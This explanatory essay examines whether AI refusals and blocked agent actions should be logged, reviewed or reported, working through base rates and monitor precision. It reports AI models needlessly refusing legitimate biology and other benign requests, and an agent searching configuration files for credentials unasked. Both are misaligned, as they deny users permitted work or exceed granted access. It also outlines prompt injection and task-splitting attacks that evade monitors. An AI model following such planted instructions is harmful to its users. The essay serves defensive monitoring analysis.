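# Should refused requests and blocked actions of AI systems be logged and escalated as warning signs?

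## What is recorded when an AI system refuses or is blocked?

A refused request is one that an AI system declines to carry out, and a blocked action is one that a safeguard stops before the system takes it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to reply to what a person types. Their makers train the models to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and add software that stops exchanges the model might have gone along with. The same models now also work as agents, which run in a loop and at each step can issue a command, open a web page or send an email as well as write text. Agents have their own safeguards, which stop individual steps.

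After an AI system refuses a request or is blocked, the company can keep no record, keep one, show it to an employee or tell the police. Which of these makes sense depends on how much the event reveals about the person or the model behind it, and on how much harm acting would do when many of the people concerned have done nothing wrong. The word "refusal" covers different things, which makes the question harder to discuss. For example, Anthropic's API returns the label "refusal" when a separate program has stopped the exchange and the model itself has not declined anything.

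### Four kinds of event

A refusal in the strict sense is the model's own reply, some version of "I can't help with that", which training has made likely for certain requests. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Handle streaming refusals*, this reply comes back as standard text like any other answer. If the company stores conversations, the refusal is kept as part of the conversation, with its account and time. Somebody has to sort the replies to count the refusals. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used other models to label each reply as complied, refused or deflected, and drew eight replies to every request because a model can refuse on one try and answer on the next.

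A classifier block comes from a separate program that scores the exchange for harm and stops the request or reply when the score is too high. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system, built for Anthropic, that avoids running a large classifier over all traffic, which would take a lot of computation. The first stage screens every exchange with a check that takes little computation and uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the second stage, which is slower and more accurate. The system targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in a trial on real traffic it flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

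A block leaves a much tidier record than a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists fields that include a message number, the model, a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio" (sometimes empty) and a one-sentence explanation. The response technically counts as a success, so a customer who watches only for errors will miss the block. The user may still get an answer, because customers can have the interface retry the request on another model. The records of refusals and blocks also overlap. Karne found that classifiers are more likely to catch requests a model refuses than harmful requests it answers.

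An action is blocked when an AI agent proposes a step and a safeguard, such as the permission checks in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, stops it before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent that met a login error and, without asking, began to search configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic lets customers export an entry for each prompt, request, error and tool result, along with counts of decisions about tool use. Niemi, writing for the data-search company Elastic, notes that every entry includes the user's email address, organisation and session. But customers have to switch this logging on for Claude Code, and by default it leaves out the text of prompts and the details of commands. The user's employer may therefore hold the fullest record of a blocked action, or that record may not exist.

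Sometimes the safeguards block nothing, but a monitor later raises a flag, which automatically marks an event that may deserve attention. Refusals and blocks can also be flagged. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether agents are following their instructions when they move sensitive data or delete things. The system works asynchronously, so a deletion may be complete before the flag appears, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. OpenAI's *Safety* lists the resulting alert's fields for programmers, including the time, the model, the request number and a type of concern, such as a potentially unintended data transfer. OpenAI warns that such a flag establishes neither that the user broke a policy nor that the agent went against its instructions.

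### One request, from log to referral

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot user asks how to get a knife past the security gate of a named courthouse, and the model declines. The rest of the example combines what OpenAI and Anthropic describe, with invented numbers.

The company's servers log the request, the reply, the account and the time. A classifier then scores the exchange for violence, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company has set its limit at 0.8, so the exchange is flagged before any person has read it. The text and the score are separate records and can be kept for different periods. Anthropic keeps the text of chats that its systems flag as violations for up to two years and the scores for up to seven.

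Next, software groups events by account and finds two similar questions from the week before. Some misuse is visible only at this stage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Grouping is harder when the user reaches the model through another firm's product, because the AI company sees only that firm's account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* therefore recommends that firms attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for each end user that hides the person's name.

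Once an account has three flags, the system sends the case to a human reviewer, and the flag becomes an alert. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that automated systems can pick up a signal without capturing intent, so reviewers also look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time. The reviewer may find that the question about the knife follows eleven chapters of a crime novel, and close the case. Otherwise, the user may get a warning or lose the account. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, that decision takes into account severity and earlier violations, and users can appeal it. OpenAI's alert describes a request, whereas its "safety case" is about the account or user. It contains an identifier, the word "warning" or "deactivation", and sometimes a reason.

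Few cases go further. OpenAI investigates more deeply when it sees signs of serious real-world harm, and it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described one case in a letter to a Canadian minister. An automated system had detected the account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge. After human reviewers examined the account, OpenAI banned it in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the same account to the police under its revised criteria. O'Leary did not mention in the letter whether ChatGPT had refused any of the person's requests.

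Referrals for sexual material involving children require no test of imminence. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* commits the company to reporting every instance, including mere requests, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. A failed attempt is therefore enough for a referral. OpenAI filed 75,027 reports there in the first half of 2025, sometimes several about one user.

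### Recording, alerting and reporting

Someone who wants companies to "take refused requests seriously" may be asking for any of three policies. One is to keep a record of the requests, which requires storage and a deletion date. Nobody has to read the record, but it can leak.

Another option is to alert a person, but this takes a reviewer's time and lets a stranger read a private conversation. For this reason, Anthropic's retention rules for its most capable models let staff read stored conversations only through a controlled process, for example after one is flagged, and Anthropic logs each access.

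Reporting to an outside authority goes much further than logging, because it can give someone's name to people who can search a home or make an arrest, and the company cannot undo that disclosure. A person can consistently support logging and oppose referral, but it is difficult to support referral without logging because investigators cannot examine records the company has discarded.

Alerts can also go to people outside the company who are not authorities. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that a business can receive alerts about its own agents, and that a user whose agent the monitor has paused can read the findings and sometimes let the work continue. In these cases the alert goes to the person whose instructions are in question, who is often best placed to know what those instructions meant.

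### What an event may point to

The obvious explanation for a refused request is that the user meant harm, and for a blocked action, that the model went beyond its instructions. The model may have done so out of overeagerness, through a misunderstanding or, in the worst case, to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic reports many examples of the first two causes and says it does not currently see the third in practice.

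A third party can also cause a refusal or a block. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on these attacks and on cases where the user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. On planted instructions, monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99. But detecting a harmful action does not show who caused it. Chat users face the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so content the user never typed can trigger a block.

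A category such as "cyber" gives the topic of an event but not its cause. The safeguard may have been too cautious. Anthropic notes that benign work can trigger the categories for cybersecurity, biology, AI development and general harms. Another category covers attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and a programmer can trigger it with a template that asks the model to fill in a "thinking" section before it answers. Some events are deliberate tests. OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that many of the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts came from the company's own staff probing the system.

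### Base rate, recall, false positive rate and precision

Four numbers describe how well a flag identifies misuse. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them are harmful, and a classifier flags 67.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

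In the table, 73% of flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 5%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that are flagged, while precision is the share of flags that are correct, which depends on how common harmful requests are. The same classifier would reach a precision of about 95% if half of the requests were harmful, and test collections often have a similar mix. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is much rarer in the world than in a benchmark built to study it, so they report recall at a false positive rate below 10%, because neither figure changes with the proportion of harmful cases.

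Published figures also differ in what they measure. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that caught 93.1% of harmful chunks at a setting that flagged at most 5% of harmless traces. A trace is the record of an agent's work and a chunk is a piece of one. Because the two rates use different units, readers can't calculate precision from them, even if they know the base rate. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured is the share of all exchanges flagged, rightly or wrongly, and corresponds to the 67 in 1,000.

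### The case for using these events, and the case against

A failed attempt is informative because whoever made it still wants the forbidden answer and can ask again in other words. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a corporate travel assistant for a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up passwords), claiming it is for a security test. After several refusals, the user gradually steers the model towards malicious content. A company that discards refusals would keep only the later exchanges, which may look mild on their own.

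Companies already act on some failed attempts. OpenAI lists trying to bypass safety filters as one reason for an account warning. Anthropic charges customers for blocked requests in three categories, including biology, to make mass attempts to bypass its safeguards more expensive. It limits the charge to categories where it measures few false positives, which suggests that blocks in other categories are weaker evidence of misuse.

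The case against treating these events as warning signs is that most of them may be innocent. Anthropic describes the safeguards on its Fable 5 models as intentionally broad. It tells cybersecurity workers to expect frequent blocks and does not recommend the models for professional biology research. In those fields, a log of blocks could mostly record specialists doing their jobs. OpenAI also warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that its systems may flag legitimate security research, and in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the user broke a rule.

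A broad safeguard is tolerable when a mistake only delays the user or gives them an answer from a weaker model. But triggering it is a poor basis for suspicion unless people with bad intent do so many times more often than everyone else. The ratio between those two rates is called the likelihood ratio. If a business has not given its users separate identifiers, OpenAI may also respond to suspicious cybersecurity traffic by suspending the whole organisation's access to the model, including for people who sent none of that traffic.

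## How much does one refusal say about the person who asked?

A refusal is evidence against a user only if models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Researchers measure this by sending a model prompts they have already labeled harmful or harmless. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take in images as well as text, uses H for the share of harmful requests the model refuses and F for the share of harmless requests it refuses. The likelihood ratio of a refusal is H divided by F. If a model refuses 60% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones, the ratio is 10. If the ratio is 1, a refusal is no evidence either way about whether the request was harmful, and if it is below 1, a refusal makes it less likely that the request was harmful.

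### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability that a refused request was harmful depends on the likelihood ratio and on the base rate. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 5, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

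odds after the refusal = odds before the refusal × (H ÷ F)

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that an AI system is 10 times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one. A refusal then raises the odds that the request is harmful from 1:9,999 to 10:9,999, a probability of about 0.1%. That factor of 10 would have to exceed 9,999 before a refused request was more likely to be harmful than harmless.

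### A test with 200 proteins

In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) published counts that give a real ratio. They had built a screen for plans to edit genomes and wanted to compare it with language models doing the same job. They sent each model 200 protein sequences, the strings of letters that stand for a protein's building blocks, and asked it to allow, flag or refuse each one. Half were "toxin proxies", proteins tagged with the keyword "toxin" in the public database UniProt, and half were benign proteins from the same database. Models often declined to take part instead of giving a verdict, and these replies are the refusals in the table.

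| Model | Toxin proxies refused | Benign proteins refused | Likelihood ratio | Harmful requests per 10,000 refusals, if 1 request in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | none | none |

With Opus 4.8's ratio, a refusal raises the probability that a request is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000, so nearly all refused requests would still be harmless. In the test, 71 of the 89 sequences that Opus refused (80%) were toxin proxies. That share is much higher, even with the same ratio, because half of all the test sequences were toxin proxies.

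The ratio is also unstable. Allowing only for chance, a standard approximation suggests the true ratio for Opus could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 6.1, and the range is wider still because some of the proteins are related. Ali and colleagues then repeated the test on 844 proteins, including the original 200. Opus refused 368 of 482 toxin proxies and 24 of 362 benign proteins, a ratio of 11.5. Sonnet refused 399 of the toxin proxies and 136 of the benign proteins, a ratio of 2.2. The original 200 contained just over a quarter of the benign proteins (100 of 362). Either those 100 happened to include three-quarters of the benign proteins that Opus refuses (18 of 24), or Opus responded differently to some of the same proteins the second time. The second explanation is plausible because companies update their models and the same query does not always get the same answer. Even with a ratio of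 11.5, only about 11 or 12 in 10,000 refused requests would be harmful.

Refusals from a more cautious model can be weaker evidence. In the larger test, Sonnet refused a greater share of toxins than Opus did (83% against 76%), but it also refused 38% of the benign proteins, against 7% for Opus. Researchers who study detection use one measure for how well refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests and another for how readily the model refuses anything. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports that attaching an empty picture can shift the second measure, although the picture reveals nothing about what the user wants.

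### From harmful content to harmful intent

All 200 sequences came from the researchers, who meant no harm. The ratio of 3.9 therefore measures how well a refusal distinguishes toxins from other proteins. The ratio for distinguishing dangerous people from innocent ones is usually lower, because innocent people, such as venom researchers, also ask about toxins.

If everyone with bad intent asks about a toxin, 30% of innocent researchers do too, and Opus reacts only to the protein, then Opus would refuse 71% of the people with bad intent. It would also refuse 71% of the innocent researchers who ask about toxins and 18% of the rest, or about 34% overall. The likelihood ratio for intent is therefore 71 divided by 34, or about 2.1. Under the other two assumptions, this ratio can't exceed the ratio for content, and the two are equal only if no innocent researchers ask about toxins.

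In a real conversation, a user may state a purpose along with the sequence. If the model takes that purpose into account, its refusals could be better evidence of intent. But people can lie about their purpose, and the protein test offers no evidence on whether stated purposes make refusals more informative.

### Refusals of harmless requests

AI models sometimes refuse harmless requests. To test for this, Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, and Cui and colleagues built the larger OR-Bench, both collections of prompts that look unsafe but are safe. A model that reacts to single words might, for example, refuse a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on prompts from ten public collections and found that current models now rarely fail the older tests of needless refusal.

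Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of OR-Bench's hardest prompts, and a separate classifier blocked another 17.4%. If a company logged both as "refusals", most of those entries would be its classifier's decisions. Chance also plays a part, so two people can send the same prompt and end up with different records. Jordan sent the refused prompts, except the openly harmful ones, to the models four more times and found 9 to 144 prompts per model that were sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

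Collections of tricky prompts exaggerate how often ordinary users are refused. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives the best recent estimate for ordinary use. Its test used 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. WildChat's creators had removed toxic prompts, but a few harmful ones may remain, so some of these refusals could be justified.

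A model cannot refuse more than 100% of harmful requests, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by F, the share of harmless requests it refuses. If F is 2.3%, the ratio is at most about 43, and if F is 4.3%, it is at most about 23. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, even a model that refused every harmful request and 2.3% of harmless ones would produce about 230 harmless refusals for each harmful one. Even so, it may be worth keeping a record of refusals, since this takes little effort. But a reviewer who received an alert for every refusal would read hundreds of innocent conversations to find one that mattered, and the total workload would grow with the size of the service.

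The maximum likelihood ratio of a refusal is far lower in specialist fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts at several levels of risk, with the lowest-risk prompts written to be legitimate research requests. Three models refused more than half of these, so even if they refused every dangerous prompt, the likelihood ratio of a refusal would be below 2. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusal was slight evidence that a prompt was benign rather than borderline. OpenAI has since replaced that model, but the result shows that a model can refuse often without refusing riskier prompts more often.

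The low refusal rates on everyday prompts are compatible with the high rates in biology. Few people ask a chatbot about pathogens, so the topic alone may change the odds of harm before any refusal. The refusal is further evidence only to the extent that the model refuses harmful biology questions more often than legitimate ones. A company that applied the everyday ratio to a biologist would count the topic twice, once on its own and again as part of the refusal.

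### Who gets refused innocently

The clearest measurements are for biologists. Apart from the protein test, Ali and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 refused two of five legitimate research plans, both of which involved switching off a gene to study cancer.

These tests did not compare occupations, so for other groups the argument rests on how closely their questions resemble those of someone dangerous:

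- A doctor in an emergency department may need to know what dose of a drug is lethal.
- A novelist may want a poisoning to be believable.
- A security researcher may ask how an attacker would exploit a flaw, in order to fix it.
- Someone who has just read about a chemical attack may only be curious about how the weapon worked.

A chatbot may refuse someone who tells it about suicidal thoughts. Flagging that conversation would correctly identify a problem, but treating the person as a threat to others would be a mistake, and a response designed for suspected attackers could harm someone in distress. A log entry that records only "refused" and a broad category such as "violence" or "self-harm" may not contain enough to distinguish a person in distress from someone who might harm others.

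### Refusing a request and judging it harmful

A model's explicit judgement that a request is harmful can be much stronger evidence than its refusal. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, asked general-purpose models whether prompts were harmful, without asking them to answer the prompts. GPT-4 flagged 86.8% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of benign ones, so it was about 58 times as likely to flag a harmful prompt as a benign one. The models are old, and the test prompts divided more cleanly into harmful and benign than real requests would.

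The larger protein test supports the same conclusion. Opus flagged 32 of the 114 toxin proxies and 5 of the 338 benign proteins on which it gave a verdict. Among those proteins, a toxin proxy was about 19 times as likely to be flagged as a benign protein, compared with a likelihood ratio of 11.5 for a refusal to take part. Ali and colleagues describe a refusal as a policy response that correlates with hazard, and they caution against treating it as a finding that the sequence is hazardous. A company can sensibly tell its model to avoid a whole subject because mistakes there could do serious harm, even when nearly everyone who asks is innocent.

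A company that wants to find misuse would therefore do better to have a separate model assess each request than to rely on whether the chatbot refused. But a ratio of 58 is still far from proof. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, only about 1 in 170 of the requests that the separate model marked would be harmful.

### The refusal-twin test

Companies already use separate monitors, which may also flag conversations in which the chatbot declined. Pramod and colleagues tested how often this happens by building "refusal twins". They used 548 simulated conversations in which a user leads an agent towards a harmful goal through a series of smaller requests. Another model had marked the first step in each conversation that was harmful in itself. To make each twin, the researchers copied a conversation up to a chosen point and added a message in which the agent refused to go on. They made three twins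 of each conversation, 1,644 in all. The agent refused at the first harmful step in one, at the final goal in another, and somewhere in between in the third.

The most informative twins are those in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, because by the benchmark's definition it had not yet done anything harmful. Each monitor was set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless conversations. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48% of these twins when run on most of the models. A monitor that judged the intent behind the whole conversation flagged 82 to 99% of them on the nine models where it had a workable setting.

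The monitors that judged actions gave the refusal message itself almost the lowest possible suspicion score, and when they flagged a conversation, it was because of something earlier in it. The monitor that judged intent usually scored the refusal between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. When the agent explained that it was declining because the task looked like fraud, this monitor treated the explanation as confirmation of fraud.

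Pramod and colleagues treat these flags as false positives. In their ethics statement, they call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that in real use, conversations that were about to end harmlessly would be interrupted or sent to a human reviewer. They also caution against taking the monitors' high overall scores as evidence that the monitors are ready to control real traffic.

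When an agent refuses a harmful request, the user has still made it, and Pramod and colleagues accept that a monitor looking for such requests has grounds for suspicion. They object that the flag prevents nothing, since the agent was about to refuse anyway, and that it uses up reviewers' time meant for attacks in progress. But their own inspection of early flags also supports treating these requests as suspicious. Of 21 flags that monitors had raised before the first harmful step in the original conversations, 18 were for preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or building a profile of a private person. Most people would want to know about a user who had asked for those things.

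A flag on a twin is wasted if its purpose is to stop an agent from doing damage, but correct if its purpose is to identify people who may try again, because the researchers built every twin from a harmful goal. The test therefore includes no innocent people whom the model refused, so it cannot show how often a monitor would wrongly flag them.

That gap matters most for monitors that treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. If a chatbot refuses a legitimate biology question and the monitor treats the refusal as confirmation of bad intent, the monitor repeats the chatbot's mistake. The company might then count the refusal and the monitor's flag as two pieces of evidence. Bayes' rule allows their likelihood ratios to be multiplied only when the flag adds information that the refusal did not already contain, and a flag based only on the refusal adds none.

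### What refusals miss

Because of selection effects, the people in a record of refusals are not a representative sample of people who misuse AI. A model refuses most readily when a request is openly harmful, so the record over-represents people who ask openly, whether out of inexperience, curiosity or a wish to test the system. Someone who misuses AI through requests that each look harmless may never appear in it.

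In the simulated conversations behind the refusal twins, each harmful goal is spread over three to thirteen requests, none of which could achieve it alone. A monitor given only the latest message scored 0.90 at telling harmful from harmless (0.5 is chance), while a monitor given the whole conversation so far scored 0.96. All nine models that ran both versions did better with the whole conversation. The extra information is in the connection between requests, which a log of single refusals does not capture.

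When a harmful request looks harmless, the model refuses it about as often as it refuses a harmless one. H then roughly equals F, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, however well the model does on openly harmful prompts. If half of all harmful requests looked harmless, Opus's ratio in the first protein test would fall from 3.9 to about 2.5.

Models also fail to refuse some open misuse. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answered prompts that they themselves had classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 30% of the time, and Mistral Large more than half the time. In the larger protein test, Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed all 482 toxin proxies, often describing them as defensins, proteins that help organisms fight microbes. A company looking for people working with toxins would have found none of these requests in a log of Haiku's refusals.

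An answered request is therefore weak evidence of innocence. In the first protein test, Opus engaged with 29 of the toxin proxies and 82 of the benign proteins, so an answer reduces the odds of harm to about a third. For misuse in which each step looks harmless, an answer does not change the odds.

The selection effect also makes the total number of refusals a poor measure of how much misuse occurs. The total rises when a company makes its model more cautious, even if users behave as before. It falls when fewer people attempt misuse, but also when just as many people attempt it and stop asking openly.

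## What happens when misuse is rare and users number in the hundreds of millions?

A separate classifier gives better evidence of misuse than a refusal does. But on a service with hundreds of millions of users, even an accurate classifier will be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Harmful conversations are so rare that if the classifier wrongly flags even a tiny fraction of the harmless ones, those false flags will outnumber all the harmful conversations.

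### How precision depends on the base rate

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Harmful conversations make up a share b of the total and the detector flags a fraction r of them, so correct flags amount to b × r of all conversations. Harmless conversations make up the remaining 1 − b, and the detector wrongly flags a fraction f of them, which adds (1 − b) × f. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

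precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This restates Bayes' rule from the previous section, with r ÷ f as the likelihood ratio. When misuse is rare, 1 − b is almost exactly 1, so most flags are wrong whenever f is larger than b × r.

Security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied Bayes' theorem to programs that watch computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare its target is.

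Axelsson imagined a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. Its machines write 1,000,000 log records a day, and about 20 of them are evidence of an attack, because there are two intrusions a day and each leaves traces in about 10 records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be correct. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every intrusion.

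Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. Designers should therefore compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect. Even a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day on Axelsson's network, compared with at most two real ones.

His inputs were guesses, as he acknowledged, and he treated all intrusions as one kind of event. A few of the detectors whose test results he collected came close to the false positive rate he required, so he did not call it unreachable, but several had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. He expected the problem to persist because faster computers would produce more records, while break-ins were unlikely to increase as quickly. The same could happen with chatbots. If the number of conversations doubles while the amount of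 serious misuse stays the same, the base rate halves, and a precision that is already low roughly halves too.

### A billion conversations a day

Suppose a chatbot handles a billion conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 involves serious misuse, such as planning an attack. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the serious cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of the other conversations.

The service then has 10,000 harmful conversations a day, of which the detector flags 9,000. It also flags about 500,000 harmless ones, so only 1.8% of its roughly 509,000 flags are correct. Its precision is this low even though it is 1,800 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one, a ratio far above any in the previous section.

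If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reading one day's flags takes about 42,400 hours, or 5,300 eight-hour shifts. The company would need about 7,400 reviewers working five days a week. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Precision | Eight-hour shifts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9,000 | 500,000 | 1.8% | 5,300 |
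| Misuse is 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 | 500,000 | 15% | 6,150 |
| Misuse is 1 in 1,000,000 | 900 | 500,000 | 0.2% | 5,220 |
| Recall is 100% | 10,000 | 500,000 | 2.0% | 5,310 |
| Recall is 50% | 5,000 | 500,000 | 1.0% | 5,260 |
| False positive rate is 0.5% | 9,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.2% | 52,200 |
| False positive rate is 0.005% | 9,000 | 50,000 | 15% | 615 |
| 100 million conversations a day | 900 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 530 |
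| One minute for each flag | 9,000 | 500,000 | 1.8% | 1,060 |

Precision would rise by about the same amount if misuse were ten times as common or if the false positive rate were ten times lower, but only the lower rate would reduce the workload. Perfect recall would catch another 1,000 serious cases a day and hardly change precision or the number of reviewers needed. Precision doesn't depend on the size of the service, so a small company with the same detector would have the same share of wrong flags, but it could hire enough people to read them.

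Flags with a precision of 1.8% can still be useful. A reviewer would find one serious case in about every 57 flagged conversations, or in a little under five hours of reading, and many people would think that time well spent if it prevented an attack. But at this scale, strangers would read half a million innocent conversations every day. Recording the flags would still cost little, but if the company sent every flag to the police without review, it would file about 56 reports on harmless conversations for each report on a harmful one.

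### Which of these numbers has anyone measured?

A billion conversations a day is a reasonable order of magnitude for ChatGPT, given OpenAI's user figures. The company announced more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and had 1.2 billion weekly users by September, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). A billion conversations a day would be about six a week for each of those weekly users. If everyone chatted equally often and false flags fell at random, about one user in seven would have a conversation wrongly flagged within a year. In practice, false flags would probably cluster on people whose work or interests resemble misuse, so they would affect fewer people more often.

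The false positive rate of 0.05% comes from the trial of Anthropic's weapons classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues ran in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The first published version of these classifiers had flagged 0.38% of exchanges, which made it hard to use. The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so the false positive rate is about 0.05% at most.

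The false-flag rate for all kinds of misuse could well be higher, though. A company that ran ten such classifiers, each for a different danger, might wrongly flag up to 0.5% of exchanges, which would take 52,200 shifts a day, as the table shows. Conversations also often contain several exchanges, and each one can be wrongly flagged.

Flag rates on public test data are a poor guide to flag rates on a company's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two other systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on Anthropic's traffic one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

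The closest published figures for the base rate of misuse concern the sexual abuse of children. Thorn (2026), a nonprofit that develops child-safety technology, reported that about 1.1 trillion files were processed in the first half of 2026 and 1.4 million were suspected abuse files, or about 1 in 784,000. Because this is a rate of suspected material per file, it can't be used as the rate of misuse in chatbot conversations.

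OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same period a year earlier, according to WIRED's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. These counts don't yield a base rate either. OpenAI says it may report the same content more than once, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports. More users, new ways to upload images and better detection could all have contributed to the increase.

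No major AI company appears to have published what share of its conversations involve serious misuse, how much misuse its detectors catch in real traffic, what share of flags its reviewers uphold, or how long each review takes. A company could release the last two fairly easily by counting its reviewers' decisions and hours.

The base rate is hard to measure even with access to the conversations. In the example, a random sample of a million conversations would contain about 10 serious cases, and reading it would take about 10,400 shifts. Counting automatically with the example's detector would be faster, but the count would be about 51 times the true number. The detector's recall is even harder to measure, because someone has to find the cases it missed, which are about 1 in a million of the conversations it did not flag.

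### What a second stage gains and loses

A company can cut false flags by running a slower, more careful check on everything the first detector flags. Suppose this second stage keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones. In the example, that leaves 8,100 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. Precision rises from 1.8% to 45%, and reviewing the remaining flags takes 189 shifts a day.

The second stage also lowers recall, because a harmful conversation now has to trigger both stages. Overall recall is 90% of 90%, or 81%, so the company misses 1,900 serious cases a day instead of 1,000. The table compares this second stage with a more lenient one and a stricter one, again using assumed rates.

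| Second stage | Flags left for people | Precision | Overall recall | Eight-hour shifts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509,000 | 1.8% | 90% | 5,300 |
| Keeps 95% of correct flags and 10% of false ones | 58,500 | 15% | 86% | 610 |
| Keeps 90% of correct flags and 2% of false ones | 18,100 | 45% | 81% | 189 |
| Keeps 70% of correct flags and 0.5% of false ones | 8,800 | 72% | 63% | 92 |

A company can recover some of the lost recall by loosening the first stage, because a program, rather than a human reviewer, checks the extra flags. Anthropic did this. In Cunningham and colleagues' trial, the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, which would be 55 million exchanges a day on a service that handles a billion. The full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. We can't tell from the trial how many of those 109 were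 harmful, since that would require knowing how much harmful traffic there was.

Cunningham and colleagues separately tested their systems against people trying to break them. They counted an attack as high-risk if it drew detailed answers to more than five dangerous test questions. Testers found one such attack in about 198,000 attempts on the new system and 13 in 695,000 attempts on an older design, which also flagged more real traffic (0.073%). A better detector can therefore reduce both false flags and missed attacks, although one success is too few for a precise comparison.

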